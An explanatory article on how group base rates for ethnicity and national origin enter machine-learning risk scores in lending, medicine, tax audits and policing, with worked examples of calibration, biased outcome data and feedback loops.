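# Ethnicity and national origin in machine-learning risk scores

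## What is a group base rate, and how does it enter a risk score?

A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a person is to have a given outcome, such as defaulting on a loan, committing fraud, overstaying a visa or failing in a job. Banks, employers and public agencies use these scores to decide whom to lend to, whom to interview and whose benefit claims to investigate. To build a score with machine learning, developers collect the files of people whose outcomes they know, and a program adjusts a formula until its results match those outcomes as closely as possible. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, compare the ideal score to a lookup table that gives, for every combination of facts on file, the share of people with those facts who had the outcome. No real data set has enough people to fill such a table, so practical models approximate it. The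 organisation using the score then sets a threshold and treats people above it differently from people below it.

A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom an outcome occurs. If 100 of every 1,000 borrowers in a group default, the group's base rate of default is 10%, which is also the estimated risk for a member about whom nothing else is known. Recorded base rates often differ between groups defined by ethnicity or national origin, and a model can sometimes predict better by using the difference.

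Ethnicity means membership of a group marked by shared ancestry, language, religion or culture, and courts treat it as overlapping with race. National origin is the country that a person or their ancestors came from. Nationality is citizenship. A French citizen whose parents came from Algeria and spoke Kabyle at home is French by nationality, Algerian by national origin and Kabyle by ethnicity. Ethnicity and national origin are protected characteristics, traits on which the law restricts unequal treatment, while several discrimination laws treat nationality differently. The three are harder to separate in a data set. An agency that records only nationality still holds information about national origin, since most holders of a given passport have family roots in the same country.

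A risk score is calibrated if its predictions match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 10% of people with a score of 10% should have the outcome. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) distinguishes calibration across the whole population from calibration within each group. A score can be calibrated across the population but too low for one group and too high for another, because the errors cancel. Debates about ethnicity mostly concern calibration within each group.

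### Statistical discrimination and prejudice

Economists studied the use of group averages in decisions about individuals long before lenders had machine learning. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, describe statistical discrimination as the use of an easily observed trait as a stand-in for something relevant that the decision-maker cannot observe. The decision-maker treats the group's average as evidence about its members and need not dislike the group. Examples in Lever's *Statistical Discrimination* (2016) include insurers who charge young drivers more and employers who expect women of childbearing age to take maternity leave and so turn them away.

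The older economic theory started from prejudice. In Gary Becker's 1957 model, Black and white workers are equally productive, but employers dislike hiring Black workers and accept lower profits to avoid it. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, explains the standard objection that unprejudiced employers would earn more and should eventually take over the whole market through competition. Later versions avoid this conclusion by assuming that job search is slow and costly. If some firms will not hire Black workers, those workers have worse prospects elsewhere, so even unprejudiced firms can pay them less.

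In the early 1970s, Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow independently explained discrimination without relying on prejudice. In *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, Phelps (1972) compared the employer to a traveller in a strange town who always dines outside the hotel. The traveller will sometimes miss a better dinner, but the rule is rational if checking restaurants takes too much effort and the hotel's is probably worse. An employer who thinks Black applicants are less qualified on average, and who finds it expensive to examine each one, uses skin colour in the same way. Phelps thought this belief might come from the employer's own records or from a general view that racial hostility leaves people disadvantaged as they grow up. He did not offer the theory as an excuse, writing that discrimination is "no less damaging to its victims for being statistical", and he did not claim that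 most discrimination works this way.

### The Phelps estimate

Each person in Phelps's model has a true quality that the employer cannot see, and a test result that equals the true quality plus random error. The employer also knows the average quality in the person's group. The best estimate of an individual's quality is a weighted average:

estimate = r × individual's signal + (1 − r) × group mean

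Here r is the reliability of the signal, which is the variance of true quality within the group divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. It ranges from 0 to 1, and Aigner and Cain (1977) note in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* that it equals the squared correlation between the test and the quality it measures. If the test is perfect, r is 1 and the group mean has no effect on the estimate, while if the test is worthless, r is 0 and the estimate for everyone in the group is the group's average.

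Suppose two loan applicants with identical files both score 640 on some measure of creditworthiness, but one belongs to Group A, which averages 600, and the other to Group B, which averages 620. If r, the reliability of the score, is 0.5, the lender's estimates are 620 for the first applicant and 630 for the second. If r is 0.9, they are 636 and 638. The gap between the two estimates is always (1 − r) times the gap between the group means, so it shrinks as information about individuals improves.

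A lender who did not know which group each applicant belonged to would pull both scores towards the average of all applicants. If the groups are of equal size, that average is 610, and at a reliability of 0.5 both applicants would get an estimate of about 625. A model that does not use the protected characteristic is called blind, and one that takes it as an input is called aware. The aware estimate is about five points lower than the blind one for the applicant from Group A and about five points higher for the applicant from Group B.

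Groups can also differ in how well the test measures them. Suppose both groups average 610, but r is 0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other. An applicant who scores 700 gets an estimate of 691 in the well-measured group and 655 in the badly measured one. Below the average, the advantage reverses, and a score of 520 becomes 529 in the well-measured group and 565 in the badly measured one. Aigner and Cain thought such a difference was plausible, and cited evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, a US college entrance exam, predicted the college grades of Black students less reliably than those of white students.

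Aigner and Cain argued early on that Phelps's model contains no economic discrimination, which they defined as unequal pay for equal productivity. In the model, each worker earns the employer's best estimate of what they will produce, and two groups with equal average ability earn equal average pay. The argument is correct for wages that rise in a straight line with the estimate, but a lender either approves or refuses a loan. If the lender requires an estimate of 670, then of two applicants with scores of 700, the one from the well-measured group gets the loan and the one from the badly measured group does not, though the groups are equally creditworthy on average. A cut-off below the average would favour the badly measured group instead. Fang and Moro report a related result by Cornell and Welch that when candidates far outnumber jobs, nearly all the jobs go to the group about which employers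 have more information.

Aigner and Cain also assumed that employers' beliefs about group averages are right, since employers who get them wrong should lose out to competitors. Onuchic surveys more recent economic models that drop this assumption. In these models of inaccurate statistical discrimination, evaluators hold false beliefs about a group, or rely on reports from earlier evaluators without allowing for those evaluators' bias. This is a problem for risk scores too, because the Phelps formula returns a precise-looking number even when the group mean in it is wrong.

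### Arrow and self-fulfilling beliefs

Phelps took the difference between groups as given. Arrow's 1973 model, as Fang and Moro describe it, begins with two groups that do not differ, even in their members' costs of acquiring a skill. Firms must pay to test whether a worker has the skill, and they pay the skilled wage only to workers who pass.

Suppose a skilled worker produces output worth 100, each test costs 10, and unskilled work pays 30. If half of a group is skilled, a firm tests two people on average to find one skilled worker, which costs 20, and competition pushes the skilled wage up to 80. If firms believe that only a quarter of another group is skilled, they expect to test four people at a cost of 40, so they offer 60. Becoming skilled raises a worker's wage by 50 in the first group but only 30 in the second, so a worker whose training would cost 40 trains only if he or she belongs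 to the first group. If enough workers are in this position, the skilled share of the second group settles at a quarter, which makes the firms' belief true.

This happens only for some beliefs, depending on how the costs of training are spread across workers. Arrow's version also had a gap, because a worker who expects to fail the test has no reason to apply for the skilled job. Coate and Loury fixed this in 1993 with a model in which firms see an imperfect signal of skill. Firms demand a stronger signal from the group they think is less skilled, which lowers that group's return on training. In their model, workers and firms would all be better off if the disadvantaged group trained as much as the other group, but no single worker or firm can bring that about.

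Employment records could look the same under Phelps's theory and Arrow's, with fewer skilled people in one group than in the other. A model fitted to either set of records would use that difference. Someone building a risk score therefore can't tell from an accurate base rate alone whether earlier decisions created it.

Some critics object to the theory of statistical discrimination itself. The economist William Spriggs, as reported by Quartz, called it an example of how racism creeps into modern economic theory. Onuchic cites a similar argument by Tilcsik, that people who learn the theory may come to regard stereotyping as useful and acceptable. She answers that only some of the models present discrimination as efficient, and that in Arrow's it is wasteful. She adds that the theories explain almost nothing about why societies sort people by one trait and not another. Both points seem right,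 but neither rules out Tilcsik's worry, which is about how people use the theory.

### From base rate to individual risk

Default is a yes-or-no event, so a lender wants a probability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the base rate with the individual's file. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

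odds of default given the file = odds from the base rate × (frequency of such files among defaulters ÷ frequency among repayers)

Suppose Group A has a default rate of 10% and Group B a rate of 5%, and in both groups a good credit file is four times as common among people who repay as among people who default. Group A's odds of default start at 10 to 90, or 1 to 9, and a good file cuts them to 1 to 36, a risk of about 2.7%. Group B's odds start at 1 to 19 and fall to 1 to 76, a risk of about 1.3%. To repeat the calculation by counting people, with 1,000 applicants from each group, we also need to assume that 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters have good files and everyone else has a poor one.

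| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of default | 10% | 5% |
| Good file, defaults | 20 | 10 |
| Good file, repays | 720 | 760 |
| Poor file, defaults | 80 | 40 |
| Poor file, repays | 180 | 190 |
| Risk with a good file | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Risk with a poor file | 30.8% | 17.4% |

Among people with good files, the gap between the groups falls from 5 percentage points to 1.4, although an applicant from Group A still has about twice the estimated risk of an applicant from Group B. Among people with poor files, the gap grows to more than 13 points. So strong individual evidence can either reduce or increase the effect of an ethnic group's base rate on estimated risk, measured in percentage points.

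A lender blind to group membership would give every applicant with a good file a 2.0% risk of default, since 30 of the 1,510 such applicants across both groups default. That figure is calibrated for the two groups combined, but it is too low for Group A and too high for Group B.

Suppose the lender flags and refuses everyone in the table with a poor file. The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who would have repaid. It is 20% in both groups (180 of 900 in Group A and 190 of 950 in Group B). The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who would have repaid, which is 69% in Group A and 83% in Group B. The lender also fails to meet statistical parity, which requires flagging each group at the same rate, because it flags 26% of Group A and 23% of Group B.

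### When ethnicity adds nothing

All these figures assume that the file is equally informative in both groups, with a good file four times as common among repayers as among defaulters. That may be false. If many members of Group A are recent arrivals with short credit histories, a good file might be only twice as common among the group's repayers as among its defaulters, and a member with a good file would then have a risk of 5.3% instead of 2.7%.

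The assumption can also fail in a way that makes ethnicity irrelevant. Suppose that in both groups 2% of people with good files default and 12% of people with poor files do, and that 20% of Group A and 70% of Group B have good files. The base rates are again 10% and 5%, but the whole difference comes from how many people in each group have good files. Once the lender has read an applicant's file, knowing the applicant's group doesn't change the predicted risk, so a blind score is calibrated in each group. Elzayn and Goldin state more generally that if a score is calibrated within every group, group membership adds no information about the expected outcome beyond the score.

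Aware scores can also meet that condition, because they already include ethnicity. The useful question about a real lender is therefore whether a blind score, which leaves ethnicity out, is calibrated in each group. Elzayn and Goldin observe that if it is not, anyone who wants to predict the outcome has an incentive to treat people with equal scores differently by group.

### How ethnicity gets into a score

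A group base rate enters a risk score most directly when the developer includes ethnicity or national origin as an input, along with income and debts. The model then in effect starts each applicant from their group's base rate, as in the table.

Ethnicity can also enter a risk score through proxies, which are inputs such as postcode or language skill that are not protected characteristics but carry information about one. According to *Classification*, many inputs that are each weakly related to a group can together identify its members accurately. Deleting the ethnicity column may therefore leave the predictions almost unchanged.

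The last way a group base rate can enter a risk score is through the outcomes that developers use for training. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, imagines a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, that definition puts them at a disadvantage even when they do the job better than their colleagues. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, similarly criticize US courts' risk tools because developers train them on rearrests, a biased record of who commits crimes.

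How a group base rate enters a risk score affects which legal claim a person can bring. In US law, disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. The nearest European term is direct discrimination. Disparate treatment can include statistical discrimination by people with no hostility to the group, although Starr (2023) documents US practices that are hard to reconcile with a ban on it, such as using race-specific actuarial data to calculate damages for injuries. Disparate impact is the US term for a neutral rule that burdens a protected group more without sufficient justification, and its nearest European equivalent is indirect discrimination. Claimants support a disparate impact case with statistics comparing outcomes between groups, which Zatz (2016) interprets as evidence that individuals suffered harm because of their protected status.

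## What does a model gain by using ethnicity?

If a score that ignores ethnicity is too low for one group and too high for another, a lender may charge different prices to people who are equally likely to default, or a doctor may overlook patients who need a test. The argument for using ethnicity is that it can correct these errors. How much the correction helps depends on what the organisation does with the score, and the group whose scores change may end up worse off.

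### An audit of a US online lender

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019. Software approved and priced every loan without human involvement. The researchers had all the inputs to the platform's risk model, but not the model or its scores.

They tested for unequal pricing by comparing the lender's returns across groups, as Gary Becker proposed. A lender that estimates risk correctly charges riskier borrowers enough extra interest to make up for their extra defaults, so loans to each group should earn about the same. If loans to one group earn less, the lender has probably charged that group too little for its risk. Loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, while loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%.

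Default rates alone could not have shown this, because even a lender that judges everyone accurately will see different default rates if one group has more borrowers near the highest risk it accepts. The rates were 13.4% for Black borrowers, 12.4% for Hispanic borrowers, 10.7% for White borrowers and 10.6% for Asian borrowers.

The researchers also checked two other explanations for the gap in returns. This lender accepts lower returns from safer borrowers, but its target returns for Black borrowers were among the highest of any group. Black borrowers might also have shopped around more and taken only cheap offers, but the gap remained when the researchers estimated returns as if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer.

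They then trained their own blind model on the lender's inputs. It was well calibrated for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers but clearly underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers. The lender's real model appears to have made the same error, because among borrowers paying the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers. An aware model, which also received estimates of each borrower's ethnicity and gender, was calibrated for every group.

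Hispanic borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, yet the blind model was calibrated for both, because their files already accounted for the difference.

It is unclear why the files failed to do the same for Black borrowers. The researchers suggest that borrowers may differ in how much they can rely on friends and relatives for money in hard times, which a credit file does not record. If so, ethnicity is a proxy for that missing information, and a lender that could measure it directly might not need ethnicity.

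### Why overall accuracy barely moved

The AUC ("area under the curve") is a common measure of a model's accuracy. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The blind model scored 0.665 and the aware model 0.667, a difference well within the margin of error.

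The AUC can miss large errors because it depends only on how a model ranks people. If a lender added five percentage points to everyone's estimated risk, the AUC would stay the same. Raising one group's scores by a similar amount mainly affects comparisons between its members and everyone else. Black borrowers made up only about a tenth of the sample, so raising their scores may change the AUC only slightly.

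The two groups in the earlier table have default rates of 10% and 5%. If Group A supplies only 200 of 2,000 applicants, a blind model gives everyone with a poor file a risk of about 19%, although 31% of such applicants from Group A default. An aware model corrects that error, but the AUC rises only from 0.80 to 0.81. The blind model seriously underestimates risk for a tenth of applicants, yet a developer who looked only at the AUC might conclude that ethnicity hardly matters.

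In other data, the effect may be small on both counts. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), a study of mortgage lending, found that adding race had little or no effect on fairness in three of the model types it compared.

### Who would gain and who would lose

US lending law forbids the ethnicity-aware model, so Coots and colleagues could only simulate its effects. In their simulation, the approval rate for Black applicants fell by about 3 percentage points, and their average interest rate rose by 0.8 points. Approval rates in the other ethnic groups rose by about 1 point, with little change in their interest rates. Better calibration would therefore reduce Black applicants' access to credit, which is an example of a conflict between fairness criteria.

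The average loan to a Black borrower in the data was $8,668, so an extra 0.8 points of interest would add roughly $130 over three years. About 87% of the Black borrowers repaid, and under the aware model they too would pay more because other members of their group had defaulted. The lender would gain, as would applicants from other groups who narrowly missed approval under the blind model. Some Black applicants might also benefit from being refused a loan they could not repay.

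The audit covers one lender, and the blind model is a reconstruction, although the evidence from interest rates makes it more believable. Since the aware model used gender as well as ethnicity, the simulated changes may not be due to ethnicity alone. The comparison of returns also doesn't detect unfair refusals, because a lender that turned away creditworthy Black applicants at random but priced its remaining loans accurately would pass the test.

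### Inferring ethnicity from names and addresses

US law bars lenders from collecting applicants' ethnicity for loans other than mortgages, so the platform estimated it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). BISG starts with the ethnic make-up of a person's neighbourhood in the census, then uses Bayes' rule to adjust for how common the person's surname is in each group.

Suppose 20% of a neighbourhood belongs to Group A, so the odds that a resident belongs to it are 1 to 4. If one in 500 members of Group A has a certain surname, against one in 10,000 other people, the surname is 20 times as common in Group A. For a resident with that surname, the odds of belonging to Group A are therefore 20 times as high, or 5 to 1, which is a probability of about 83%.

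This calculation assumes that within an ethnic group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. The assumption fails if, for example, recent immigrants have distinctive surnames and settle in the same districts. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, found that the method is consistently poor for small groups. *STRATA* (2025), which presents another method of inference, reports that BISG is wrong for 15.1% of Florida voters. It also cites Greenwald and colleagues, who found that such errors distorted measured gaps in small-business loan approvals by up to 43%.

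Mistakes in labeling people's group often make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 70% of Group B and 60% of Group A, but a fifth of the people whom an auditor labels as Group A really belong to Group B. If those people are typical of Group B, the auditor will measure an approval rate of 62% for Group A and a gap of 8 points instead of 10. Coots and colleagues accept that the true differences between groups may be larger than the ones they report.

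The aware model used BISG probabilities, which partly reflect where borrowers live, so some of its improvement over the blind model may come from information about neighbourhoods rather than from ethnicity itself.

### Race in medical equations

The case for models that use ethnicity is stronger in medicine than in lending, because a higher risk score can get a patient a test or a treatment, while it counts against a loan applicant. Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, argues that race is one more fact that can help predict disease, and that doctors need not know why before using it.

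Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, tested diabetes risk models on survey data from about 18,000 US adults. Their blind model, which left out race and ethnicity, predicted diabetes from age and body mass index. Among Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1%, about 2% had diabetes. Screening is generally worthwhile above a risk of about 1.5%, so some Asian patients who should have been screened would have been missed. A blind model with many more inputs, including family history and income, was still miscalibrated.

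Even so, the gain from an aware model was modest. The two models gave the same recommendation to 84% of Asian patients, 93% of White patients and 97% of Black patients. If a screening costs $100, including the patient's time, the researchers value the aware model at about $1.50 per person on average and almost $8 per Asian person. The gain is small because most patients whose recommendation changes have a risk close to the 1.5% threshold, where the benefits of screening equal its costs, so it makes little difference whether they are screened.

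The same group reached a similar result for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (2025). At least 95% of people got the same decision from both models. The gains were much larger when care was scarce. If only the riskiest quarter of patients can have a drug, some of those who miss out would benefit from it considerably, so ranking patients correctly matters more. The researchers add that including race and ethnicity can make predictions worse if the difference between groups comes from how doctors diagnose the disease rather than from the disease itself.

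The argument about thresholds applies only partly to lending. A lender that refuses loans it expects to lose money on gains little by reclassifying applicants near its break-even point. But those applicants may care a great deal, since a refusal can leave them unable to pay for a car repair.

In kidney medicine, using race harmed many Black patients. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly. Earlier studies had found higher creatinine levels in Black people, so the standard US equations gave Black patients a higher estimate of kidney function than other patients with the same test result. But patients not yet on dialysis start to gain priority for a transplant only when their estimate falls below 20. If the race term raised estimates by 15%, a Black patient's estimate would rise from 18 to 20.7, and the patient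 would have to wait longer to start gaining priority.

The body that runs the US transplant system banned equations with a race term in July 2022 (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*). In January 2023 it began to give Black patients credit for the waiting time they had lost. Researchers at three Boston hospitals found that more than 21,000 patients had been credited with a median of 1.7 years (reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Transplants for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then levelled off.

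Removing race from the kidney-function equation made it less accurate. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (2023) defends the old equation because a given estimate, such as 75, meant almost the same measured kidney function in Black patients as in others. Under the 2021 race-free equation, the same estimate means different measured kidney function in the two groups. That equation tends to underestimate kidney function slightly in Black people and overestimate it in everyone else, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney tests for people with diabetes.

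But a correction that works in one country may fail in another. A British study of 266 Black patients, *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity* (2021), found that the older equation typically overestimated kidney function by 20 units with the race term and by 7 without it. A better test may also make race unnecessary. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (2024) reports that race was not associated with accuracy when equations used cystatin C, another substance in the blood. This fits the Phelps formula, in which the group average matters less as individual measurements improve.

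The transplant policy was still in place in June 2026 (Glasgow, 2026, *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List*). Outside transplantation, the change is incomplete. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were still urging clinicians to use race-free estimates in decisions about medication. In October, *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) described adoption by health systems as uneven.

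Heart medicine has moved in the same direction, with less loss of accuracy. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (2025) found that the race-free PREVENT equations were better calibrated across ethnic groups than the older equations that included race. Finer categories show larger errors for some groups. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (2026) measured calibration with a ratio that equals 1 when predictions are right on average. The ratio was 1.18 for Asian patients overall, but 1.06 for Filipino patients and 1.39 for Korean patients. An aware model given only the category "Asian" would not capture this variation.

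Some developers still include race in their models. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) presents a model that includes race because 35.9% of Black patients in its data had a cardiovascular event within three years, compared with 20.7% of White patients. Without race, the model would underestimate a typical Black patient's risk by about 3 percentage points.

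### Population forecasts, bias tests and individual decisions

Most objections to using ethnicity concern decisions about individuals. People object less to forecasting a total for a population, partly because group averages predict totals much better than they predict individual outcomes. Suppose a health authority knows that 2% of adults in an ethnic group have undiagnosed diabetes. A random sample of 10,000 of them would contain about 200 cases, and nearly always between 170 and 230. The authority can plan staff and supplies from that estimate, but it learns little about any one member of the group, who has a 98% chance of not having the condition.

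Researchers can make such estimates without making decisions about the people in the data. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), for example, used BISG to study political representation in Los Angeles, because California does not record ethnicity when people register to vote. A wrong guess about one voter makes the estimates slightly less accurate but does not harm the voter.

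Testing a model for bias is similar. The lending audit used borrowers' inferred ethnicity after the platform had made its loans, so nobody's interest rate depended on it. Without it, the researchers could not have found that returns differed by ethnic group. People may still object to a company guessing their ethnicity and storing the result, especially since a lender could use the same ethnicity probabilities in its scoring model to decide who gets a loan.

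A population forecast becomes treatment of individuals when a person's chance of a benefit or burden depends on their group. Suppose a tax authority can inspect 1,000 of 100,000 taxpayers. Group A has 10,000 members, of whom 2% commit fraud, and the other 90,000 taxpayers have a fraud rate of 1%. The authority could use these rates to forecast lost revenue or decide how many inspectors to hire without treating anyone differently. If it picked the 1,000 at random, every taxpayer would have a 1% chance of inspection, and the authority would expect to find 11 cases of fraud.

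If the authority instead used the forecast to direct its inspections and inspected only Group A, it would expect to find 20 cases. Each member of the group would now have a 10% chance of inspection, and everyone else would have none. At the end of the year, the authority's records would show 20 cases of fraud in Group A and none elsewhere. Defenders could point to the nine extra cases, and critics to the 980 innocent people inspected, all from Group A. Sending inspectors to certain districts because many members of Group A live there would have a similar effect, even if no inspector knew anyone's ethnicity.

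## Do recorded differences between groups measure differences in risk?

A tax authority that inspects only Group A will have fraud records only for Group A, even if people in other groups also commit fraud. Most agencies check some people in every group, but often at unequal rates, so their records depend both on how common fraud is in each group and on how often investigators check that group.

Suppose Groups A and B each contain 10,000 people who claim a benefit, and 5% of each group claim fraudulently. Investigators check a random 40% of Group A and a random 10% of Group B.

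| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual fraud cases | 500 | 500 |
| Checks | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Recorded fraud cases | 200 | 50 |
| Recorded cases per claimant | 2% | 0.5% |
| Recorded cases per check | 5% | 5% |

The agency's records contain four times as much fraud for Group A as for Group B. If a developer trains an aware model on all 20,000 files and counts unchecked people as honest, the model will assign a risk of 2% to members of Group A and 0.5% to members of Group B. Both figures are too low, and they differ only because the agency checked Group A more often. A blind model could reproduce part of the gap through proxies. If the developer uses only the 5,000 checked files, the gap disappears.

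The error can also persist. If the agency divides next year's 5,000 checks in proportion to recorded cases, Group A will get 4,000 of them again. The next set of records will contain the same fourfold gap, which officials may take as confirmation that the groups differ in risk.

The hit rate, or number of cases found per check, reveals the error here only because investigators chose people at random within each group. In practice, they usually start with the claims that look most suspicious. Suppose 1,000 people in each group have suspicious claims, of which 20% are fraudulent, compared with about 3.3% of the other claims. In Group B, investigators would use all 1,000 checks on suspicious claims, for a hit rate of 20%. In Group A, they would also check 3,000 ordinary claims, which would lower the hit rate to 7.5%. Group B would have the higher hit rate and Group A more recorded fraud per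 claimant, although fraud is equally common in both.

Checking a random sample from each group avoids both mistakes. With 1,000 random checks per group, the agency would find an average of 50 cases in each, and usually between 36 and 64.

Lenders have a similar problem because they can't observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If the lender in the earlier example approves only applicants with good files, it will record default rates of 2.7% for Group A and 1.3% for Group B, even though 10% of all Group A applicants and 5% of all Group B applicants would default if approved.

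Satellite location data let researchers compare police records with how people actually drove. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) studies 222,838 drivers in Florida for Lyft, a ride-hailing company whose app records their speed. It estimates that police were 24% to 33% more likely to ticket a driver from an ethnic minority than a white driver travelling at the same speed. The researchers found no discernible difference in how the groups drove, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025). The results may not hold for other drivers or other states. Insurers typically raise prices after a speeding ticket, so unequal ticketing can also affect what people pay for car insurance, as the Becker Friedman Institute points out.

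### Mistaken beliefs about groups

Officials may check one group more often because they have false beliefs about it. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, showed the effect of such beliefs in a hiring experiment. They recruited 589 people in the United States and India to answer 50 maths questions. Another 577 people, acting as employers, saw profiles of these workers, including their country, and offered a wage for each. The employers earned more if the workers they hired had answered more questions correctly.

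On average, employers offered 32.9 cents to Indian workers and 30.7 cents to American workers. The Americans had scored slightly higher, at 37.0 compared with 36.4, though the difference could easily be due to chance. But the employers believed that the Indians had scored almost three points higher, and when the researchers gave them the correct averages, they changed their later offers accordingly. An economist who assumed that the employers knew the true scores would instead conclude that they were prejudiced against Americans.

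Economists who study discrimination have rarely tested whether beliefs about groups are accurate. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 studies of discrimination from ten economics journals and found only seven that did. Differences in accidents and reoffending did not explain the extra tickets given to minority drivers in Florida, so the Florida researchers suggest that police were hostile to minorities. But officers who wrongly believed that minority drivers were more dangerous might have written the same tickets.

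An employer who never hires from a group gets no evidence of how its members would have performed, so a false belief about them may go uncorrected. A model trained on that employer's records lacks the same evidence.

### What the outcome data measure

Even if an agency checks every group equally, its data may record something other than the conduct it wants to predict. Criminal risk scores, for example, predict rearrest, a missed court date or a new conviction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, found that researchers testing these scores often give too little attention to how such outcomes get recorded.

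Suppose 20% of people released from jail reoffend in both Group A and Group B, but police catch half the reoffenders in Group A and a quarter in Group B. The rearrest rates will be 10% and 5%. A model that gives members of Group A a score of 10% and members of Group B a score of 5% will be calibrated for rearrest in both groups, but wrong about reoffending. A calibration test that uses rearrest data can't detect this error.

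Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point out that reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. They argue that a fairness rule that makes a model worse at predicting rearrest may therefore not make it worse at predicting crime. The lack of reliable data on offending weakens any inference that a group with a higher rearrest rate reoffends more, but it also makes it hard to say how much of a gap in rearrests comes from policing.

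Fraud models, such as those that Dutch and Danish agencies have used, can have the same weakness. A model trained to identify claims that officials thought worth investigating will predict their suspicions, which may not match actual fraud.

US tax audits show how much the choice of outcome can matter. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) thoroughly audits a random sample of returns to estimate how much tax people underreport. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) combined nearly 72,000 of these audits with data on about 148 million returns. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though it did not use race to select returns.

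Much of the gap was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The researchers used the random audits to simulate whom the IRS would have audited if it had known how much each claimant misreported. The table compares the results with actual audit rates.

| How the IRS selects claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection, tax year 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
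| Largest overclaims of refundable credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest total underreporting of tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Refundable credits are benefits that the IRS pays even to people who owe no income tax. Its main programme for auditing people who claim these credits looked for overclaims. But the claimants who underreported the most tax overall were often hiding business income, and they were disproportionately non-Black. Overclaimed credits and hidden income both cost the government money, and which one the IRS looks for determines which group it audits more. Targeting total underreporting would recover more money, although each audit would cost more.

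Ordinary audits are also a less reliable source of training data than random ones. The IRS conducts about 70% of ordinary audits by post and generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer does not reply in time. Some recorded overclaims may therefore come from people who were entitled to the money but did not understand the letter or could not find the documents.

### Feedback loops

When an agency uses a score to decide whom to check, the score influences the data for the next version of the model. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in predictive policing, which uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. The Markup (2021) describes a study in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran drug-crime records from Oakland, California, through the policing software company PredPol's algorithm. The algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods,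 although surveys show similar rates of drug use across races.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explain the process with a model of one police officer and two areas. Each day the officer visits one area, chosen at random with a probability equal to its share of recorded crime. If the officer finds a crime there, the area's total goes up by one.

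If crime is equally common in both areas, the officer's records may never show that it is. The long-run split of patrols depends on the starting records and on luck. If each area starts with one recorded crime, every split is equally likely. If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, patrols eventually go almost entirely to the second area. The records then correctly show more crime in the second area, but they greatly exaggerate the difference.

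The researchers also simulated patrols in the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded drug crime. Based on estimated drug use, one area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the model eventually sent all of them there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

Ensign and colleagues propose giving less weight to crimes that officers discover in areas they visit often. In the benefit fraud example, the agency could divide each group's recorded cases by the share of that group it checked. That gives 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500 for Group A and 50 ÷ 0.1 = 500 for Group B, which are the true totals. The method works only if the agency knows each person's chance of being checked and nobody's chance is zero.

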